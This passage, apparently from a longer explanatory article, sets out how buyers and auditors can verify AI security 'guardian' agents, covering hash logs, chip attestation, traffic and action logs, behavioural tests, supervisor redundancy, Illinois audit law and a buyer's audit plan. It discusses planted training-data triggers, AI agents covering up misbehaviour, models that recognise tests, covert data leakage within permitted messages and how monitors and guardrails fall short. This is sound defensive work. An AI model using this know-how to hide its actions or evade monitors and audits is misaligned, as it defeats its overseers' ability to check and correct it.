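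An auditor can't rebuild a large language model this way. Training costs too much to repeat, and small differences in how thousands of chips do the arithmetic would change the resulting weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The auditor can hash the weights to confirm that the guardian uses the tested model. But if an attacker planted a trigger by poisoning the training data, the tested model already contains it, so the hash will still match.

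### A public log of updates

An update can make a review out of date within hours. To address this, a vendor can record the hash of every new program, rule file, model and prompt in a public append-only log, from which it can't secretly remove entries. The installed agents then refuse anything whose hash isn't in the log.

The log has a summary hash computed from all its entries. If the vendor alters an old entry, the summary no longer matches the copies that other people have saved. An agent can check an entry without downloading the whole log, because the log combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. For a log with a billion entries, the agent needs about

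log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30

hashes, or roughly one kilobyte. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose false website certificates.

A log would have made the suspicions about Kaspersky much easier to test. Even a rule sent to only a few customers would have needed a public entry, and researchers could have demanded the file behind it. Customers could also have compared their rules with the newest entries to see whether Kaspersky was withholding any.

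The operator might show one version of the log to the public and another to a chosen victim, so several independent organisations have to save and compare its summaries. Someone also has to examine the updates, since a log proves only that the vendor published an update's hash. A vendor that wants to keep its prompt confidential could publish the hash and show the text only to auditors.

### How a chip can vouch for a server

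A customer's computer can check an update before installing it, but many guardians will run on a vendor's servers, which the customer can't inspect. The customer can get some evidence through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software a server is running. It works roughly like this:

1. As the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that loads.
2. The customer's device sends the server a new random number.
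3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The device checks the signature, looks up the hash in the public log, and sends its data only if it finds a match.

The random number prevents a dishonest server from replaying an old statement that it saved when it was running approved software.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers with attested, publicly logged software can read it. The servers delete the data after they respond. They have no remote shell, so even Apple's administrators can't log in.

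Apple also makes it hard to single out a user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and the system that suggests servers receives no information identifying the user. A spy agency that had taken over a few servers therefore couldn't direct a particular diplomat's requests to them.

Outsiders may have to wait to examine the software. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log, so a harmful version could run for almost three months before researchers saw it. Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of their source code, which slows the researchers down.

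*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, objected that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. Apple has since partly addressed this. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components there that could leak users' data need attestation from at least two independent vendors. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices trust. A government could order it to approve a harmful version, although the public log would make that hard to hide for long.

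The hardware can fail too. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access to servers extracted keys that several chipmakers' attestation systems depend on.

Few buyers of an AI guardian can get attestation for it yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's main AI model services didn't offer customers attestation, although both companies sold the underlying technology. The paper suggests that providers could add it within two or three years if a regulator required it.

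### What attestation cannot show about behaviour

A chip can attest that a server loaded a certain model, but not that the model is honest or competent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this difference in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, using a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's answers before users see them. They ran the agent and guardrail in a protected area of an Amazon server. The server could supply a signed statement with each answer, containing a hash of the guardrail's code and a hash of the question and answer.

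They then tried to cheat the check by altering the guardrail 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times, and it caught every change. The protected setup slowed the agent's answers and the guardrail's checks by about 25% to 38%. It also needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one, but only about 19 cents an hour.

But one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test. A customer could therefore have had proof that the guardrail checked every message, even though it missed almost half of the unsafe ones. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code and practise getting past it.

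The agent's language model ran on another company's servers, so the proof covered the code that sent the request but not the model that answered it. Many guardians will have the same gap. Some services might offer signed receipts instead, but *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records for AI services, warns that they don't prove which weights the service used or that it added no hidden prompt. A more basic problem, according to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is that the receipt comes from the company whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

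Even on a server with attestation, the chip's statement can cover too little. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device then computes. If the hash covers the program and weights but not the prompt, a vendor can change the guardian's behaviour without changing the hash. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes that the statement include the settings and filters that shape a model's answers. A guardian's statement should also cover its prompt and list of tools.

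### What data leaves the machine

An auditor can find out what a guardian sends by installing it on a test laptop, filling the laptop with invented documents that contain unusual phrases, and recording all network traffic for two weeks. If one of those phrases appears in a message to the vendor, the guardian sent part of a document. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the vendor has to supply a way to read it before encryption.

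This proves what left the laptop during those two weeks, but the guardian might send more data after an update, or from the laptop of someone it has instructions to watch. The operating system can give a stronger guarantee by blocking every address and type of message that the buyer hasn't approved.

A dishonest guardian could still hide information in permitted messages. Suppose it may send only a severity from 1 to 5, and the operating system fills in the rest and controls when each message is sent. Each message can carry at most log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits, so 1,000 messages a day could carry about 290 bytes. That is enough to leak several passwords but far too little for a collection of documents. If the guardian could add a paragraph of comments to each message, the limit would be thousands of times higher.

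Traffic records also don't show what the vendor does with data it legitimately receives, such as the web addresses that Avast passed to Jumpshot. The auditor has to inspect the vendor's databases, contracts and deletion records, and check who can log in. Records of traffic going to a Swiss address, for example, wouldn't have shown that Kaspersky's engineers in Russia kept access.

### A record the guardian cannot edit

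An auditor also needs a record of what the guardian read, changed and sent. The guardian shouldn't write this record itself, because a hijacked guardian could falsify it, just as the eScan malware falsified the date of the last update.

Rein, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that developers should protect the systems that record an agent's actions as carefully as other critical security systems. Rein notes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding their misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Agents may get better at hiding it, so it makes sense to protect the records before then.

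The operating system or permission service can record each request as the guardian makes it and send a copy to a separate machine that the guardian can't reach. The auditor can test the log by having the guardian perform 50 known actions and checking that all 50 appear. If any are missing, the guardian can act without being recorded.

Even a complete log doesn't show why the guardian did something. It may show that the guardian opened a message from a hospital, but not whether the guardian was investigating fraud or had misunderstood its instructions. The model's written reasoning can help, but it may be wrong or misleading.

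Monitoring systems also need outside checks. After OpenAI gave Rein and Kaufman deep access, they found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### Logs that expose the people in them

A full log of a guardian's work would be a second copy of everything private that it had read. If the accountant's employer kept such a log, a thief who stole it could read about the chemotherapy without touching the accountant's laptop. Apple left general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute for this reason. Its servers can send out only the types of records that Apple has chosen in advance.

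Apple's solution is harder to copy in a guardian because an auditor must be able to reconstruct what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to log, for example, that the guardian opened message 8,114 at 10:42 under the rule for invoice fraud, without copying the message. In a dispute, the auditor can ask to see that message. The log can also include a hash of the message to show whether anyone has altered the message since. The hash should use a secret key so that nobody can guess a short message such as "yes" and check whether its hash matches.

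An append-only log also seems to conflict with the right to have personal data deleted. The company can encrypt each entry's private details with a separate key and destroy that key when the details are no longer needed. The encrypted entry stays in place, so the log's hashes still match, but nobody can read the details. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or the decrypted text.

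### Testing how the guardian behaves

A buyer can use attestation and logs to confirm which guardian is running and what it has done, but also wants to know what it will do. An auditor can give the guardian hundreds of realistic cases, such as a forged note in a firewall log or a manager who asks which employees want to form a union, and measure how often it fails in similar situations.

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent cases and finds no failures. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is about

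3 / 3,000 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If the guardian makes 100,000 similar decisions a day, it could still fail 100 times a day.

A planted trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible sequences. An auditor testing a million sequences a second would need about 317 years to try them all. The auditor can try likely triggers first, such as the names of the buyer's competitors, but an attacker could choose something less obvious.

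Models also sometimes write that they are being tested, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so a good result may not carry over to real work. An auditor can make tests more realistic by using recorded cases from the buyer's own work, and can compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. The comparison would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

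If a guardian fails, its answers may not reveal the cause. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* argues that outside observers generally can't determine how a model's operator is steering it. A guardian that ignores warnings about one supplier might have learned to do so in training, or its prompt might contain a sentence about that supplier. Auditors need access to the prompt and settings to tell which, and so does anyone who has to fix the guardian.

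### Who can change the guardian afterwards

A test result applies only to the version tested, so the auditor should list every person and company that can change the guardian's code, model, prompt, tools or permissions. The list should include the outside services the guardian relies on and the support staff who can log in during an emergency. It should also name the government that could give orders to each of them.

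The auditor can check part of this list by trying to break the rules. If the vendor promises that every change needs signatures from two companies, the auditor can send a test machine a harmless change with only one signature, which the machine should refuse. The vendor should then try to send the same change through its emergency procedure, because emergency access often bypasses the normal checks.

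This proves that the test machine enforces the rule today, but not that both companies would resist a government or that one won't buy the other next year. The buyer can add a contract clause requiring the vendor to announce changes of ownership in advance and give customers time to leave. Such a clause could have warned Kaspersky's American customers before an update replaced their antivirus with UltraAV.

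### Guardians that watch guardians

Gartner recommends monitoring guardians in real time and keeping "immutable, timestamped logs" of what they do, according to IT Brew. Gartner warns that guardians could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities without independent safeguards.

A company could use a second AI to monitor the first, but that AI might need a third to monitor it, and so on. Adding more AI supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a guardian and its supervisor each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss

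0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1%. Now suppose that they use the same model, and that 5% of attacks exploit a flaw in the model and fool every copy. To miss 10% overall, each copy must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The share that both miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3%. A third copy reduces this only to about 5.0%, and no number of further copies can bring it below 5%.

A supervisor built on another developer's model would probably share fewer flaws with the guardian, but models from different developers can fail in similar ways. It is more useful to make the final check much simpler than an AI. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can stop the guardian from isolating more than 20 machines an hour. A person can read all of that code, and a forged note cannot change the limit. A person can also review a random sample of the guardian's decisions, including those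 it considered harmless.

Older security tools can provide another independent check. Gartner expects that by 2029, guardian agents will let more than 70% of companies drop about half of their existing systems for protecting AI agents. This could save money, but a company should first check whether the system it plans to remove is the only one that would detect a mistake by its guardian.

### Which audits the law requires

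Illinois passed the strongest audit law of 2026, SB 315. The governor signed it on July 6, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require independent audits.

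Morrison Foerster describes the audits under Illinois's AI safety law as safety audits of AI models, which may lead buyers to expect too much. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of whether the developer complies with the law and an assessment of its internal controls. If a developer follows its procedures, an auditor might be able to approve it without testing how its model would behave as a guardian.

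In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on a meeting between the companies and a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) later reported that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that standards for their controls and reviews by their boards are due in January.

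None of these audits alone covers a deployed guardian. A security vendor may build a guardian on an audited company's model and add its own prompt and tools, and the customer may then give the guardian access to 10,000 machines. The model developer's auditor has no duty to examine the prompt, the tools or the access. A vendor that trains its own small model may not count as a large developer. For now, buyers who want a guardian audited will mostly have to require it in their contracts.

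### An audit plan for a buyer

The buyer should choose the auditor, even if the vendor pays, and agree on what counts as failure before the tests begin. Otherwise the vendor can dismiss each bad result as a special case. The numbers in this plan are examples that a buyer could adjust.

| Question | What the buyer demands | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the reviewed version? | A public log of hashes for the code, model, prompt and tools, and an independent build of the code | The hashes differ, or a test machine runs a version that isn't in the log |
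| What data leaves? | Two weeks of readable traffic from a laptop with invented documents, and access to the vendor's storage and contracts | An invented phrase leaves without approval, or the vendor keeps or shares data beyond the agreed limits |
| What did it do? | A log that the guardian and vendor can't edit, tested with 50 known actions | Any of the 50 is missing, or the guardian can change an entry |
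| How does it behave? | 3,000 cases the vendor hasn't seen, with new cases after each change to the model or prompt | The guardian gets past a fixed limit even once, makes more errors than agreed, or does clearly better when it mentions a test |
| Who can change it? | A full list of people and companies with access, and attempts to install a change with one signature | A machine accepts the change, or the auditor finds someone who isn't on the list |
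| Does its supervisor help? | The same attacks on the guardian and its supervisor | The supervisor misses more than a tenth of the guardian's failures |
| Can the buyer stop it? | A practice shutdown without the vendor's help | The guardian keeps acting, or other protection doesn't take over |

The auditor should repeat the full plan every year and the relevant parts after each major update. If the guardian fails, the contract should let the buyer restrict it to giving warnings until the vendor has fixed the problem and the auditor has tested it again. If the guardian fails the shutdown test, the buyer shouldn't install it on any more machines.

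Someone who buys a guardian for a phone can't hire an auditor or negotiate a contract. Consumer organisations could audit the most popular products and publish the results, as they already do for cars and washing machines. They would have to buy the guardians anonymously, so that vendors couldn't send them a version that behaves better than the one on sale.
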